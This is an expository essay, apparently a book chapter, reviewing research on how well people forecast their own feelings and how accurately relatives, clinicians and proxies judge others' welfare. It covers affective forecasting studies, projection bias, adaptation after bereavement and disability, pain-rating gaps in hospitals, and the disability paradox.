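Most of this research concerns unusual events, but people more often need to know how they will feel tomorrow or at an afternoon meeting. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) compared such forecasts with experience in two studies. In the first, 209 Australian adults answered up to nine prompts a day for a week, rating four pleasant and four unpleasant feelings on a scale from 0 to 100. They predicted their feelings for the whole week before it began, and for the next day every evening.

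People's forecasts for the next day were slightly too high, by 3 points for pleasant feelings and 6 points for unpleasant ones. Overestimating both differs from the usual pattern of impact bias. A whole day contains good and bad events, and people may have exaggerated the effects of each.

The forecasts for the week were less accurate. People expected unpleasant feelings to average about 40, but their ratings during the week averaged about 24. Moeck and colleagues describe the errors in their studies as small, which is fair for the daily forecasts but not for the weekly one. The true error may be somewhat smaller than 16 points, because people answered only 71% of the prompts and may have ignored more of them when upset.

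People forecast how they would remember their feelings more accurately than they forecast the feelings themselves. Each evening they also rated the day as a whole. For unpleasant feelings, these ratings averaged 29, almost exactly what they had forecast, while their ratings during the day averaged 24. A researcher who compared only the forecasts with the evening ratings would have found almost no error. Moeck and colleagues suggest that people may rely on memory both to forecast and to recall their feelings, in which case errors in memory would affect both.

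People's forecasts predicted differences between people better than differences between one person's days. If one person's forecasts of pleasant feelings were on average 10 points higher than another's, her actual feelings were about 8 points higher. But when someone's forecast was 10 points above her usual forecast, she felt only about 2.6 points better than usual the next day, so she could tell which days would be better but exaggerated the difference.

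The second study was about unpleasant events. Each morning for two weeks, 69 students and alumni of Stanford University named the thing they were least looking forward to that day and predicted how it would make them feel, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the evening they rated how it had made them feel. The researchers excluded events that had clearly not happened.

The events turned out a little better than people had feared. People overestimated their negative feelings by 0.16 points and underestimated their positive ones by 0.15, which this time fits the pattern of impact bias. Their errors for boredom and anxiety were about twice as large as for negative feelings overall, but they forecast sadness and disgust accurately. Relative accuracy was better than in the Australian study. When someone expected an event to be one point more unpleasant than her usual worst event, it was about half a point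 more unpleasant.

Some of this overestimation would appear even if people had no bias, because someone who picks the event she dreads most is more likely to pick one she dreads too much than too little. People also gave the evening ratings from memory, just after saying whether the event had gone as expected. But dentist appointments and difficult meetings make up much of what people dread in an ordinary week, and these forecasts were wrong by only about 4% of the scale.

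### Judging the future by present tastes

A forecast can also go wrong because the person herself will change. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, proposed a simple formula for this. Their everyday example is shopping on an empty stomach, when people buy too much because they choose next week's food with today's appetite. *Projection bias* is the tendency to expect one's future tastes to be more like one's present tastes than they will be. The formula is

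predicted utility = (1 − α) × u(c, s′) + α × u(c, s)

where c is what the person will have, s′ is the state she will be in when she has it, and s is the state she is in now. The function u gives the utility of having c in each state. The number α measures the bias. At 0 she foresees the change in her tastes perfectly, and at 1 she assumes that they won't change at all.

Suppose a woman is thinking of moving from a city to a village. By her present tastes, life in the village would be worth 3 out of 10. Once she had lived there for a while she would come to like the quiet, and it would be worth 7. If her α is 0.4, she predicts

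0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2 + 1.2 = 5.4

She knows she would grow to like the village, but she underestimates how much, so her forecast is 1.6 points too low. If staying in the city would be worth 6 to her both now and later, she will stay and be one point worse off than if she had moved. The bias does harm only when tastes change, so if village life were also worth 7 by her present tastes, she would make no error, whatever her α.

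### Five years after a major event

One important reason tastes change is *adaptation*, the fading of a change's effect on welfare as the person gets used to it. Odermatt and Stutzer (2017), in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, tested whether people foresee it. They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a yearly survey of the same people. From 1991 to 2004, participants rated how satisfied they were with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10, and then how satisfied they thought they would be in five years. Neither question mentioned a particular event, so the objection about wording is much weaker here.

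Odermatt and Stutzer estimated how much people's forecasts of their own satisfaction changed between a baseline period, more than three years before an event such as the death of a spouse, and just after the event. They then estimated how much people's actual satisfaction changed between the baseline period and five years after the event. The forecasting error is the difference between the two changes. Because the method compares people with their own past answers, someone who is always gloomy about the future does not distort the result. The method also adjusts for older people's general tendency to be too pessimistic.

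The table shows changes in scale points. The last column shows how much of the change between the first and fifth years people did not predict.

| Event | Actual change, first year | Forecast change, five years on | Actual change, five years on | Error | Share not foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of spouse | −1.24 | −0.62 | +0.02 | −0.63 | 50% |
| Unemployment | −0.82 | −0.38 | −0.16 | −0.21 | 33% |
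| Disability | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.20 | 56% |
| Marriage | +0.35 | +0.20 | +0.07 | +0.13 | 48% |
| Separation | −0.60 | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.05 | |
| Divorce | −0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.14 | |

Newly widowed people made the largest error, underestimating their satisfaction five years later by 0.634 points on average. They foresaw about half of their recovery and expected to remain well below their earlier level of satisfaction, but on average they returned to it. People who had lost a job or become disabled also recovered more than they expected, though not completely. Newly married people overestimated their later satisfaction. The errors for disability and marriage are less certain than the others, and the error for marriage shrank to about a third when Odermatt and Stutzer included only people who had given both a forecast and a rating five years later.

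The sample for widowhood contains over 180,000 yearly interviews, but most are with people who didn't lose a spouse during the survey. Only 564 are first interviews with the newly widowed. Those people gave their forecasts after the death, so the study shows how well people who already know how bad widowhood feels can predict whether that feeling will last, not how well married people predict what widowhood would be like.

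The last column in the table is α from the projection-bias formula, but it has a broader meaning here because Odermatt and Stutzer let people's circumstances change as well as their tastes. A widower may become happier because he got used to living alone or because he met someone, and he may have foreseen neither. To separate the two explanations, the researchers looked at people who stayed widowed for at least five years. They can hardly have been too pessimistic about finding a new partner, since they didn't find one, yet they underestimated their later satisfaction by almost the same amount (0.627 points). People who remained disabled also underestimated theirs. Unforeseen adaptation is therefore the likelier explanation for both groups. People who stayed unemployed for five years did not adapt, and if anything they had been too hopeful.

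Pessimism might also cause unemployment, if pessimists are more likely to lose their jobs. Odermatt and Stutzer therefore looked separately at 358 people who lost their jobs because their workplace closed. This group's prediction error was 0.49 points, more than twice as large as for unemployed people in general, so pessimists' greater risk of losing their jobs can't explain the error.

In the survey, people always rated their present satisfaction just before forecasting their future satisfaction, so they may simply have given a second answer close to their first. But newly separated people rated their lives 0.6 points lower than before and still forecast a full recovery, which is what happened on average, so people do not always project their present misery forward. The researchers also found no sign that widowed or unemployed people had changed how they used the rating scale in the meantime.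 The errors were about as large when people filled in the questionnaire alone, with no interviewer present who might make them feel obliged to sound sad.

Life satisfaction is a person's judgement of their life as a whole, not how they feel from day to day, so these results apply to experienced welfare only as far as the two move together. They do suggest that people find it hard to foresee how they will adapt, even when they have a strong reason to think about the future. Experience may help, since people who married or lost a job for a second time tended to make smaller errors, but most people who are widowed have not been through it before.

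### Experiences that nobody can imagine in advance

All of these people had some idea of what they were forecasting, but the philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people facing some of life's largest choices have none. Her main example is having a first child. To choose rationally, a person has to give each possible outcome a value, and she normally values her own future experiences by imagining what they would be like. But there are some experiences that people can't imagine until they have had them. Nobody knows what a durian tastes like before eating one, and Paul thinks the same is true of what it is like to be a parent.

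Parenthood may also change what a person cares about most. A woman who now values her freedom and her work may value them much less than her child once she is a mother. Even if she could predict how much she would enjoy motherhood, she would have to decide whether her present or future preferences should count. Paul concludes that she can't choose rationally on the basis of what having a child would be like for her. She could still choose on other grounds, such as a wish to discover what parenthood is like and who she would become.

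This problem is more fundamental than impact bias, because people can correct an estimate if they know the size of its bias, but Paul's prospective parent has no estimate to correct.

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) reply in *Expecting the Unexpected* that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. Someone who has never eaten durian can ask people who have. If nine out of ten people who share her tastes in food enjoyed it, she has good reason to expect she will too, even though she can't imagine the taste. Someone deciding whether to have a child could use parents' reports in the same way.

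Paul has two answers. The first is that a person who makes such a personal choice by consulting statistics gives up her own point of view and so chooses inauthentically. This may be a reason not to base the choice on statistics, but it doesn't make them less accurate as estimates of welfare. The second is that a person can't tell in advance which parents she will resemble. That would make the reports less accurate, and more so the more people differ in how they react to the same experience.

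The problem of changing preferences is harder to solve with other people's reports. A hedonist can ignore it, because parents' reports of how their days feel are evidence about pleasure and pain even if parenthood has changed what they value. But a desire theorist still has to decide whether a person's earlier or later desires determine how well their life goes, and reports can't settle that.

### Learning from a stranger

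Gilbert, Killingsworth, Eyre and Wilson (2009) tested the value of other people's reports in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*. In their first experiment, female students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a man. Some saw his photograph and read his profile. Others saw only how much a woman they didn't know had enjoyed her date with him. Each student then went on the date and rated it. Predictions based on the stranger's rating were off by about half as much as those based on the photograph and profile.

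In the second experiment, students predicted how they would feel if another student judged their personality unfavourably. Some read the judgement, while others learned only how a stranger had felt on receiving it. Again, those who learned about the stranger's reaction made better predictions. In both experiments, people mistakenly believed that information about the event would be more useful than a report of somebody else's reaction.

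The experiments were small (25 participants in the first and 88 in the second), but a stranger's report can do better than imagination because the stranger has already been through the event, including the distraction and coping that forecasters leave out. Her report therefore doesn't contain impact bias, though it does reflect whatever is particular to her. If people's reactions vary around a common average with a standard deviation of s, using one random stranger's reaction as a forecast gives a mean squared error of 2s², because both the stranger and the forecaster differ from the average. The forecaster's own prediction has a mean squared error of b² + v, where b is its bias and v is the variance of its errors.

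Suppose b is 15 points on a 100-point scale, v is 100 and s is 10. The stranger's report has an error of 200, compared with 325 for the forecaster's own prediction. If people differ more and s is 15, the stranger's error rises to 450 and the forecaster's own prediction is more accurate. But the average of many strangers' reports would have an error of only about 225, because averaging removes the strangers' peculiarities and leaves only the forecaster's.

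These experiments only partly support Dougherty and colleagues, because a speed date is not a transformative experience. Students at one university probably agree more about a five-minute conversation than people in general agree about raising children, so s is likely to be larger for parenthood. Averaging many reports helps somewhat, but most parents chose to have children, and people who chose not to might have enjoyed parenthood less. Parents may also be reluctant to admit regret, and they can't say how they would have felt without children. Surveys that follow the same people for years before and after a birth can reduce this last problem, but they don't account for the difference between people who want children and people who don't.

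Other people's reports are easier to use after a bereavement, since hardly anyone chooses to be widowed. Odermatt and Stutzer found that the average widowed person's life satisfaction was close to its earlier level after about three years. That average is better evidence about a recently widowed man's future than his present feelings are, though he may find such a recovery impossible to imagine. It doesn't show whether he will recover faster or more slowly than most people.

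## How well do observers judge another person's welfare?

Parents, doctors and friends often have to judge how somebody else is doing. A person who forecasts her own feelings eventually finds out how good the forecast was, but an observer never has the experience she is judging. Researchers usually check an observer's estimate against the other person's own report, which is also an estimate.

### Friends and relatives

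Researchers have compared people's ratings of their own well-being with ratings by someone who knows them, using 44 samples with a total of 8,897 people. The average correlation was 0.42, so friends and relatives have some idea of who is happier than whom. But we can't tell from this correlation how accurate they are, because errors in people's ratings of themselves lower it just as much as errors in their friends' ratings do.

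Suppose people's ratings of their own welfare have a correlation of a with their true welfare, and their friends' ratings of them have a correlation of b. If the errors in the two sets of ratings are unrelated, the correlation between the sets is a × b. A correlation of 0.42 could therefore mean that both sets have a correlation of about 0.65 with true welfare, since 0.65 × 0.65 is about 0.42. It could also mean that one has a correlation of 0.84 and the other 0.5, and we couldn't tell from the 0.42 alone which was more accurate.

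Shared errors can also raise the correlation between self-ratings and observers' ratings. For example, a man who hides his misery by joking may rate himself as happy, and friends who have heard his jokes may rate him the same way.

Adding a second friend's ratings helps to show whether people or their friends judge more accurately. If people judge their own welfare much more accurately than their friends do (0.84 against 0.5), two friends' ratings of the same person should correlate at only 0.25. If friends are as accurate as the person herself, their ratings should correlate at 0.42.

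Zou, Schimmack and Gere (2013), in *The Validity of Well-Being Measures*, applied a more elaborate version of this reasoning to 335 students in Toronto and their parents. Each family member answered questions about their own life over the past six months, then answered as they thought each of the other two would. A person's own rating and a single relative's rating were about equally accurate. About a third of the variation in any one measure reflected real differences in well-being, so each measure correlated at roughly 0.6 with actual well-being.

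The method favours the relatives in two ways, which makes this result less surprising if we think of each person as the authority on her own happiness. It treats well-being as whatever the different raters' answers have in common, so if a mother has a private sorrow that lowers only her own rating, the sorrow is counted as her error. Mothers and fathers also seem to share biases about their children, which makes them look more accurate than they are. The study is therefore good evidence that relatives can judge the part of a person's welfare that she shows to her family, but it can't measure how much she keeps to herself.

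Several relatives together judge a person's well-being more accurately than one does. Zou and colleagues calculate that the average of three relatives' ratings would correlate at 0.77 with well-being, compared with 0.62 for the person's own rating. They estimated the three-relative figure from their statistical model because only two relatives rated each person in the study.

Schneider, Schimmack and Petrican studied 922 people in pairs of friends or partners, and found that agreement about life satisfaction rose as people knew each other longer, but levelled off after about three years at a correlation of around 0.34. In the 44 samples, agreement was highest for life satisfaction and general happiness and lowest for unpleasant feelings, perhaps because people hide those more.

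### Pain in hospital

These correlations measure only relative accuracy. Studies of pain also compare levels, because patients and staff usually rate the pain on the same scale. Eighty studies published between 1990 and 2016 compared patients' ratings with those of health professionals. The professionals' ratings were lower by at least a tenth of the scale in 62 studies, not clearly different in 17, and higher in only one. The gap tended to be larger for more severe pain. We would expect some of that increase from any noisy rater, as with the colonoscopy staff, but noise alone would not lower the professionals' average.

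Modanloo, Abdollahi and Behnampour (2011), in *Agreement of pain assessment between nurses and patients in the Emergency Department*, compared nurses' and patients' ratings of pain for 100 patients at a hospital in Gorgan, Iran. On arrival, the patients rated their pain at 9.13 out of 10 on average, and the nurses rated it at 7.60. Later, in the treatment area, the patients' average was 7.36 and a different set of nurses gave 5.94. The gap hardly changed (1.5 points and then 1.4), but the correlation between nurses' and patients' ratings was 0.61 on arrival and only 0.37 later, so the second set of nurses was worse at telling which patients were in the most pain.

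An average can also hide large errors in both directions. In *Pain Assessment in the Emergency Department* (Hsu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), five emergency doctors in Taiwan watched recordings of 279 patients describing their problems to a nurse. The doctors' pain ratings were only 0.7 points lower than the patients' on average. But if we take the patients' scores as correct, the doctors' ratings were at least two points too low for 37% of patients and at least two points too high for 19%. The doctors' ratings also varied less from patient to patient than the patients' own scores did. If one patient's score was five points higher than another's, the doctors' ratings differed by only about 1.5 points.

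Of the 52 patients whose pain the doctors rated much too high, 49 had said they had no pain. Some overrating of these patients is inevitable, since ratings can't go below zero. But many of the 52 had come in with dizziness, fever or nausea, and Hsu and colleagues suggest that the doctors mistook this suffering for pain. If so, the doctors' ratings may have been better estimates of the patients' welfare than the patients' own pain scores, even though they were wrong about the pain.

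The doctors may have heard some patients give their scores on the recordings, which would make the agreement look better than it was. But the patients were wearing masks because of the pandemic, which made their faces harder to read.

### When the patient's score is wrong

Some doctors think patients exaggerate. *Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians* (Alotaibi, Aljahany and colleagues, 2022) compared pain ratings for 77 emergency patients in Saudi Arabia. The doctor's rating was lower than the patient's in 70% of cases and higher in 17%. The researchers suggest that the doctors were "probably more objective", partly because all the patients whose pain the doctors had rated lower than they did improved with treatment. This is weak evidence, since painkillers also relieve severe pain.

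*Underestimation of Pain by Health-Care Providers* (Prkachin, Solomon and Ross, 2007) describes a study of back pain in which patients whose physiotherapists had underrated their pain tended to have less pain and move better four weeks later. Perhaps the physiotherapists had recognised which injuries were less serious. But correctly predicting that a patient will recover doesn't show how much pain the patient is in at the time.

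Some patients' scores in the Saudi study may be wrong. Twelve patients rated their pain higher after treatment than before it, yet at least 11 of them also said the treatment had been enough to relieve it. Some may have mixed up the two ratings. If so, their pain on arrival was worse than recorded, and the doctors underrated pain by more than the averages suggest (6.3 from doctors, 7.0 from patients).

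Patients may also change their scores on purpose. Some patients quoted in *How and Why Patient Concerns Influence Pain Reporting* said they gave lower scores because they thought they could bear more pain than other people, or that the doctor knew better than they did how much it hurt. Other patients may exaggerate to get help sooner. Hsu and colleagues mention studies in which people with foot and ankle problems gave the surgeon higher pain scores than they gave the nurse.

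Patients sometimes exaggerate or understate their pain to a doctor, so they may answer more frankly when the answer can't affect their treatment. Exaggeration could explain some of the gap between patients' pain ratings and the lower ratings staff give, but where patients understate their pain, the real gap is larger than the measured one.

### Parents and other proxies

A *proxy* is someone who reports on another person's welfare in that person's place. Proxies are most useful when the person can't answer, but researchers can check them only against people who can. In *Confirmatory validation of the french version of the Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy module*, Wallach, Ehlinger and colleagues (2023) checked parents' reports against those of 81 French boys aged 8 to 18 with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle disease that usually leaves boys unable to walk by about the age of 13.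 The boys and their parents filled in a questionnaire in separate rooms.

Scores in the table run from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), so a high score for worry means little worry. The last column shows agreement between parent and child, which is 1 when each parent gives the same score as the child and close to 0 when one score is almost no help in predicting the other.

| | Boys' average | Parents' average | Agreement |
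|---|---|---|---|
| Daily activities | 50.4 | 38.1 | 0.75 |
| Treatment | 66.8 | 61.1 | 0.45 |
| Communication | 56.9 | 46.5 | 0.23 |
| Worry | 81.2 | 56.5 | 0.15 |

Parents agreed with their sons much better about daily activities, which they can watch, than about worries, which they can't. Their scores still averaged 12 points lower than the boys' for daily activities, and 25 points lower for worry. Parents who know how the disease progresses may assume that their son worries about it as much as they do, or the boys may have worries that they don't admit. The boys' answers to the different questions about worry were also not very consistent with one another, which helps explain the poor agreement but not why the parents' average was so much lower.

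Parents seem to judge a child's pain better than health professionals do. Across 40 studies of 4,628 children, ratings by parents and other caregivers had an average correlation of 0.59 with the child's own, compared with 0.49 for health professionals. Familiarity may also help when judging the pain of adults in intensive care. In *Comparison of different pain scoring systems in critically ill patients*, the rating by the patient's nurse was within one point of the patient's own 73% of the time, compared with 58% for a researcher's rating.

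For older people, it is less clear that proxies are most accurate about what they can see. Li, Harris and Lu (2015), in *Differences in proxy-reported and patient-reported outcomes*, used a survey of people on Medicare, the American public health insurance for older and disabled people. They matched 7,780 proxy responses with 7,780 responses from people who answered for themselves and were similar in age, income, illnesses and other ways. Proxies reported difficulty with managing money in 54% of cases, compared with 14% for self-reports. For depression, the figures were almost equal (68% and 66%).

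The two groups were different people, and many of those with proxies had one because they were unable to answer. They probably did have more trouble with money, in ways that the matching missed, so the comparison doesn't show that proxies judge feelings better than practical abilities. Equal averages for depression also don't show that each proxy was right about the person they answered for.

Testing people's abilities directly avoids this problem. *Challenges and Recommendations for Proxy Reporting in Aging Research* (Baidoo, Salihu and Salihu, 2024) reports that when investigators did this, they found that proxies had overestimated older people's difficulties with walking and dressing. So proxies can be biased even about things they see every day. There is no such test for happiness or loneliness, and the paper recommends letting proxies answer "I don't know" so that they don't have to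 guess.

### Why observers misjudge

An observer has to judge from signs, such as what a person says or how her face looks. Prkachin and colleagues describe experiments in which observers watched films of patients doing exercises that hurt their injured shoulders. Observers who saw only the patients' faces rated the pain 50% to 80% lower than the patients did. One reason is that facial signs of pain can be slight and hard to notice without training.

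Another experiment with such films shows that missing information is only part of the explanation. Doctors and nurses who saw only the faces rated the pain about 4 points too low on a 15-point scale. A second group also learned the patients' own ratings but still rated the pain 2.5 points too low. The experimenters gave a third group the same information and told them that some patients were faking to get opioids. This group's ratings were about 3.5 points too low, so suspicion undid most of the benefit of knowing the patients' ratings.

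Professionals also see a lot of pain, which may change what they count as pain. In another experiment, observers decided whether people in short films were in pain. Before each film, some watched one, five or ten other clips of people in severe pain. Those who had seen more severe pain were just as good at telling painful faces from neutral ones, but they became less willing to call what they saw pain. This may be why physiotherapists and occupational therapists underrated the shoulder patients' pain more than people with little experience of pain sufferers did. People who had lived with someone in chronic pain underrated it less, so the kind of experience seems to matter.

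The observer's own state also affects the judgment. According to Baidoo and colleagues, caregivers who describe themselves as highly stressed tend to rate the health of the person they look after lower than that person does. They add that caregivers who are proud of the care they give may overlook problems that cast doubt on its quality. Observers also seem to draw on their own experience of pain. Twelve people born with almost no ability to feel pain judged pain from the shoulder patients' faces about as well as other people did, but they tended to underrate how much injuries would hurt in films of accidents that did not show the victim's reaction.

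Finally, observers' expectations about groups can distort their judgments. Hsu and colleagues cite experiments in which participants needed stronger signs of pain to recognize it in Black faces than in white ones, and note that doctors in the United States often undertreat Black patients' pain. Expectations can also lead observers to underestimate welfare, as may happen when outsiders judge life with a disability.

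### Why one correction won't do

Some observers overestimate and others underestimate, so we can't correct all their estimates in the same direction, as we did for the nurse who was always two points too high. Prkachin and colleagues describe a study of older women with osteoarthritis. On average, the women's husbands or partners rated their pain higher than the women did, while their rheumatologists rated it lower. On burns wards, experienced nurses were more likely to underestimate pain, and less experienced nurses were more likely to overestimate it.

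The direction of the error also depends on the question. In *Inability of Physicians and Nurses to Predict Patient Satisfaction*, emergency staff tended to underestimate patients' satisfaction with their care, which made patients seem worse off than they were. Doctors and nurses also each underestimated patients' pain in 20% of cases, which made those patients seem better off than they were. However, at least 96% of the patients were satisfied, so the staff could hardly have overestimated satisfaction.

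Even a correction for one group of observers and one question can make some ratings less accurate. Adding 0.7 points to every rating by the Taiwanese doctors would make their average match the patients' average, but it would increase the error for every patient they had already rated too high. The nurses in Gorgan needed a correction twice as large. When patients can speak for themselves, asking them is easier than correcting an observer's ratings. Observers are then most useful for noticing what the question leaves out, such as the misery of a patient who is dizzy but truthfully reports no pain.

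## Why do outsiders rate life with disability lower than disabled people do?

Many people with serious disabilities say their lives are good, though outsiders tend to assume otherwise. This disagreement is known as the *disability paradox*. Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people for *The disability paradox* (1999). Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent.

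Doctors seem to take a gloomy view of life with disability. Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues (2021) surveyed 714 practising doctors in the United States for *Physicians’ Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care*, and 82.4% said that people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than people without one. Doctors who had a significant disability, or a relative with one, were about as likely to say so as other doctors (84.0% versus 81.7%).

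These two results are compatible, because Albrecht and Devlieger's interviewees said how good their lives were, while the doctors compared two groups. A life can be good and still be worse than it would have been without the disability. The 82.4% also combines doctors who answered "a little worse" with those who answered "a lot worse". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) discusses a review by the philosopher Avram Hiller. He found that most disabled people lead good lives, but that in most studies they rate their well-being somewhat lower than other people do, and much lower for some disabilities. A doctor who answered "a little worse" may therefore have been right about the average.

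The disagreement is clearer when both sides rate the same condition on the same scale. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) describes a 1978 study in which dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a 0-to-1 scale, while healthy people guessed 0.39. *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999), a list compiled with the disability rights group Not Dead Yet, cites a much larger gap for people paralysed in all four limbs by a high spinal injury. Of these people, 86% rated their quality of life as average or better, but only 17% of emergency staff thought they would do so if they had the same injury. The gap isn't universal. Across 36 studies that compared patients' ratings of health conditions with the public's, patients gave higher ratings in 23, similar ratings in eleven and lower ratings in two.

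It matters which group is right because governments use ratings of health conditions when deciding which treatments to fund. A patient may also refuse an operation she needs if she overestimates how miserable she would be with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body. Outsiders may be wrong because they overlook how people adapt to disability, or disabled people may rate their own lives too highly. Disabled people may also have lowered their aims to fit their circumstances, or the two groups may be judging different things.

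### Do outsiders overlook adaptation?

Riis and colleagues tested several of these explanations with 49 patients whose kidneys had failed. A machine cleaned each patient's blood three times a week, for about three hours each time. The researchers matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. For a week, both groups rated their mood on a handheld device (a method called experience sampling), from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). They also estimated how much time they would spend in each of these moods in various circumstances, and the researchers used these estimates to calculate average moods on the same scale.

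| | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Mood measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Mood recalled at the end of the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Estimate for a typical week of their own | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Estimate for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Estimate for life without kidney disease | 1.16 | |

Healthy people thought dialysis would lower their average mood by 1.05 points, from clearly pleasant to somewhat unpleasant. The measured difference between dialysis patients and healthy people was only 0.13 points, which could be due to chance. The true gap could plausibly be as large as 0.3 points, but even then healthy people would have overestimated the effect of dialysis by a factor of more than three.

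The healthy participants could have made this error through focalism, by thinking about the dialysis machine and forgetting the rest of the week. Riis and colleagues think a failure to foresee adaptation is more likely, and they cite two earlier studies that cast doubt on focalism as the explanation. Most of the healthy participants had been told to imagine that they had already been on dialysis for at least a year, which gave them a reason to think about getting used to it. They also remembered their own week as worse than it had been (0.60 against 0.83). If healthy people are too gloomy about their own lives, they may be too gloomy about patients' lives as well, but this error is far too small to account for the whole gap.

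Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, so the unhappiest may have stayed out. The researchers checked this by giving a short questionnaire to patients who had declined. About 100 answered and rated their typical mood at 0.74, close to the participants' measured average of 0.70. That is reassuring, although some of those who didn't answer said they were too tired.

All the patients had been on dialysis for at least three months, and for over three years on average. The study therefore can't show how people feel in their first weeks of treatment, and it leaves out anyone who died or gave up treatment before the study began. Dialysis is also easier to live with than some conditions. Patients can usually work and exercise, and those in the study reported only slightly more pain than the healthy group, a difference that chance could explain. People may adapt much less well to severe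 chronic pain or depression, which consist largely of feeling bad.

### Do disabled people overrate their lives?

On average, patients' memories of the week matched their ratings during it. The memories should have been more positive than the ratings if patients were pretending to feel better for the people who care for them, or remembering good moments better than bad ones. *Unraveling fatigue in hemodialysis patients* (2020) reports that dialysis patients' later ratings may even overstate the fatigue they felt at the time. Patients could also have pretended to feel better when answering on a handheld device, but it would be hard to keep this up for the 39 prompts that the average patient answered.

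Scale recalibration is harder to rule out. A patient who has been ill for years may tap "very pleasant" for a feeling that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". This could explain why patients thought their mood would average 1.16 if they had never had kidney disease, well above the 0.83 that healthy people reported. If patients use higher numbers for the same feelings, an ordinary healthy week might rate 1.16 on their scale, and they could be right about what they have lost. Riis and colleagues conclude instead that patients don't realise how fully they have adapted.

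Riis and colleagues doubt that recalibration explains their results, because they had previously found a larger gap between patients and other people when the points on the scale were more clearly defined. If vague scales were creating the gap, clearer ones should have reduced it.

Rankings provide another test, because they don't depend on what anyone means by a number. *Are They Really That Happy?* (Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2008) studied patients with lung disease or diabetes. If these patients simply gave higher numbers to everything, they would still put their own condition in the same place as other people did in a list of conditions. They ranked it higher, so recalibration can't explain the whole disagreement. The patients' ranking could still be wrong, since they knew one condition from experience and had to imagine most of the others. They may have been too pessimistic about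 those, just as healthy people were about dialysis.

Recalibration may still explain part of the gap. *It must be awful for them* reports that people interpret rating scales differently depending on who they are and what they are asked to do. Graham (2021), in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, adds that people answer differently when they know they are being surveyed as patients, but he concludes that recalibration can't be the main explanation. He also points out that the error would have to be enormous to support some of the conclusions outsiders draw. Even if disabled people overrate their lives somewhat, it is highly implausible that someone who says her life is good would be better off dead.

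### Are the two sides judging different things?

Outsiders may be thinking about a disabled person's health while she is thinking about her welfare. In *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury*, Graham and Naci (2021) report that doctors tend to use "recovery" to mean that the patient can do more, such as follow instructions or live independently, while families tend to mean that she has a life she would find worthwhile. What a person can do is related to her welfare, but not closely enough to infer one from the other. Blindness, for example, may restrict someone less in a city designed with blind people in mind than in the countryside.

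The dialysis patients seem to have judged their health separately from their happiness. On a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor), they rated their health at 3.8, while the healthy people rated theirs at 2.2. But the two groups had similar moods. Since the patients acknowledged their worse health, denial of illness doesn't explain their cheerfulness.

People can also disagree about what counts as good health. In *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, Mavaddat, Sadler and colleagues (2021) interviewed 28 stroke survivors in England. Eight had significant physical disability but called their health good or excellent, while seven had minimal disability but called theirs fair or poor. The first eight often talked about making progress and having support from family or therapists, and several were grateful to be alive. The other seven talked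 more about pain, tiredness and worry. A test of whether someone can wash and dress doesn't measure these. The interviews can't show whether a hopeful outlook made people rate their health more highly or whether feeling well made them hopeful.

Such differences in meaning could explain some of the doctors' answers in the American survey, because "quality of life" can mean what a person is able to do as well as how her life feels. They can't explain the dialysis results, because the healthy people estimated mood on the same scale the patients used to report it.

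Iezzoni and colleagues call the idea of a disability paradox "somewhat outdated" because it assumes that people without disabilities have the authority to define a good life. Without that assumption, a disabled person's happiness with her life is no more paradoxical than anyone else's.

### Sour grapes

None of this evidence addresses another objection, that disabled people may sincerely report contentment but be content only because they have stopped wanting what they can't have. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they must be sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story to introduce *adaptive preferences*, which people form to fit the options they have. Elster objects to how the fox formed his preference, because he changed his mind without reflection once the grapes were out of reach. Another philosopher, Martha Nussbaum, objects that the fox is worse off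 without the grapes.

The economist Amartya Sen similarly worried that people who have been poor for a long time may learn to be content with very little, so their contentment is a bad measure of what they lack. Some philosophers accept that disabled people are as satisfied as they say, but conclude that welfare consists of more than satisfaction.

Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who writes about disability, argues that critics can't use adaptive preferences to dismiss what disabled people say about their own lives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her argument is aimed at Nussbaum's version of the idea. To show that a disabled woman's satisfaction is adaptive in that sense, a critic has to show that she has settled for a worse life. But the two sides disagree about whether disability makes her life worse, and her testimony is evidence on that question. A critic who assumes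 that it does will dismiss every disabled person who reports a good life, so no amount of such testimony could change his mind.

Elster's version avoids this circle because it concerns how a preference was formed, but it also proves less. The grapes may have been sour even if the fox had a bad reason for thinking so. Most people also fit their wishes to what is possible, and others don't usually take this as evidence that their lives are going badly.

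Barnes thinks a physical disability can be good, bad or neutral for someone, depending on the rest of that person's life. She can therefore also believe disabled people who say their disability has made their lives worse. Her argument does not rule out independent evidence that disability is harmful, and philosophers have offered several kinds.

One argument is that disability reduces a person's options. Adrienne Asch and David Wasserman reply that most people have more ways of finding pleasure, knowledge and friendship than they need. A blind person can have a rich experience of art through music, without developing better hearing to compensate.

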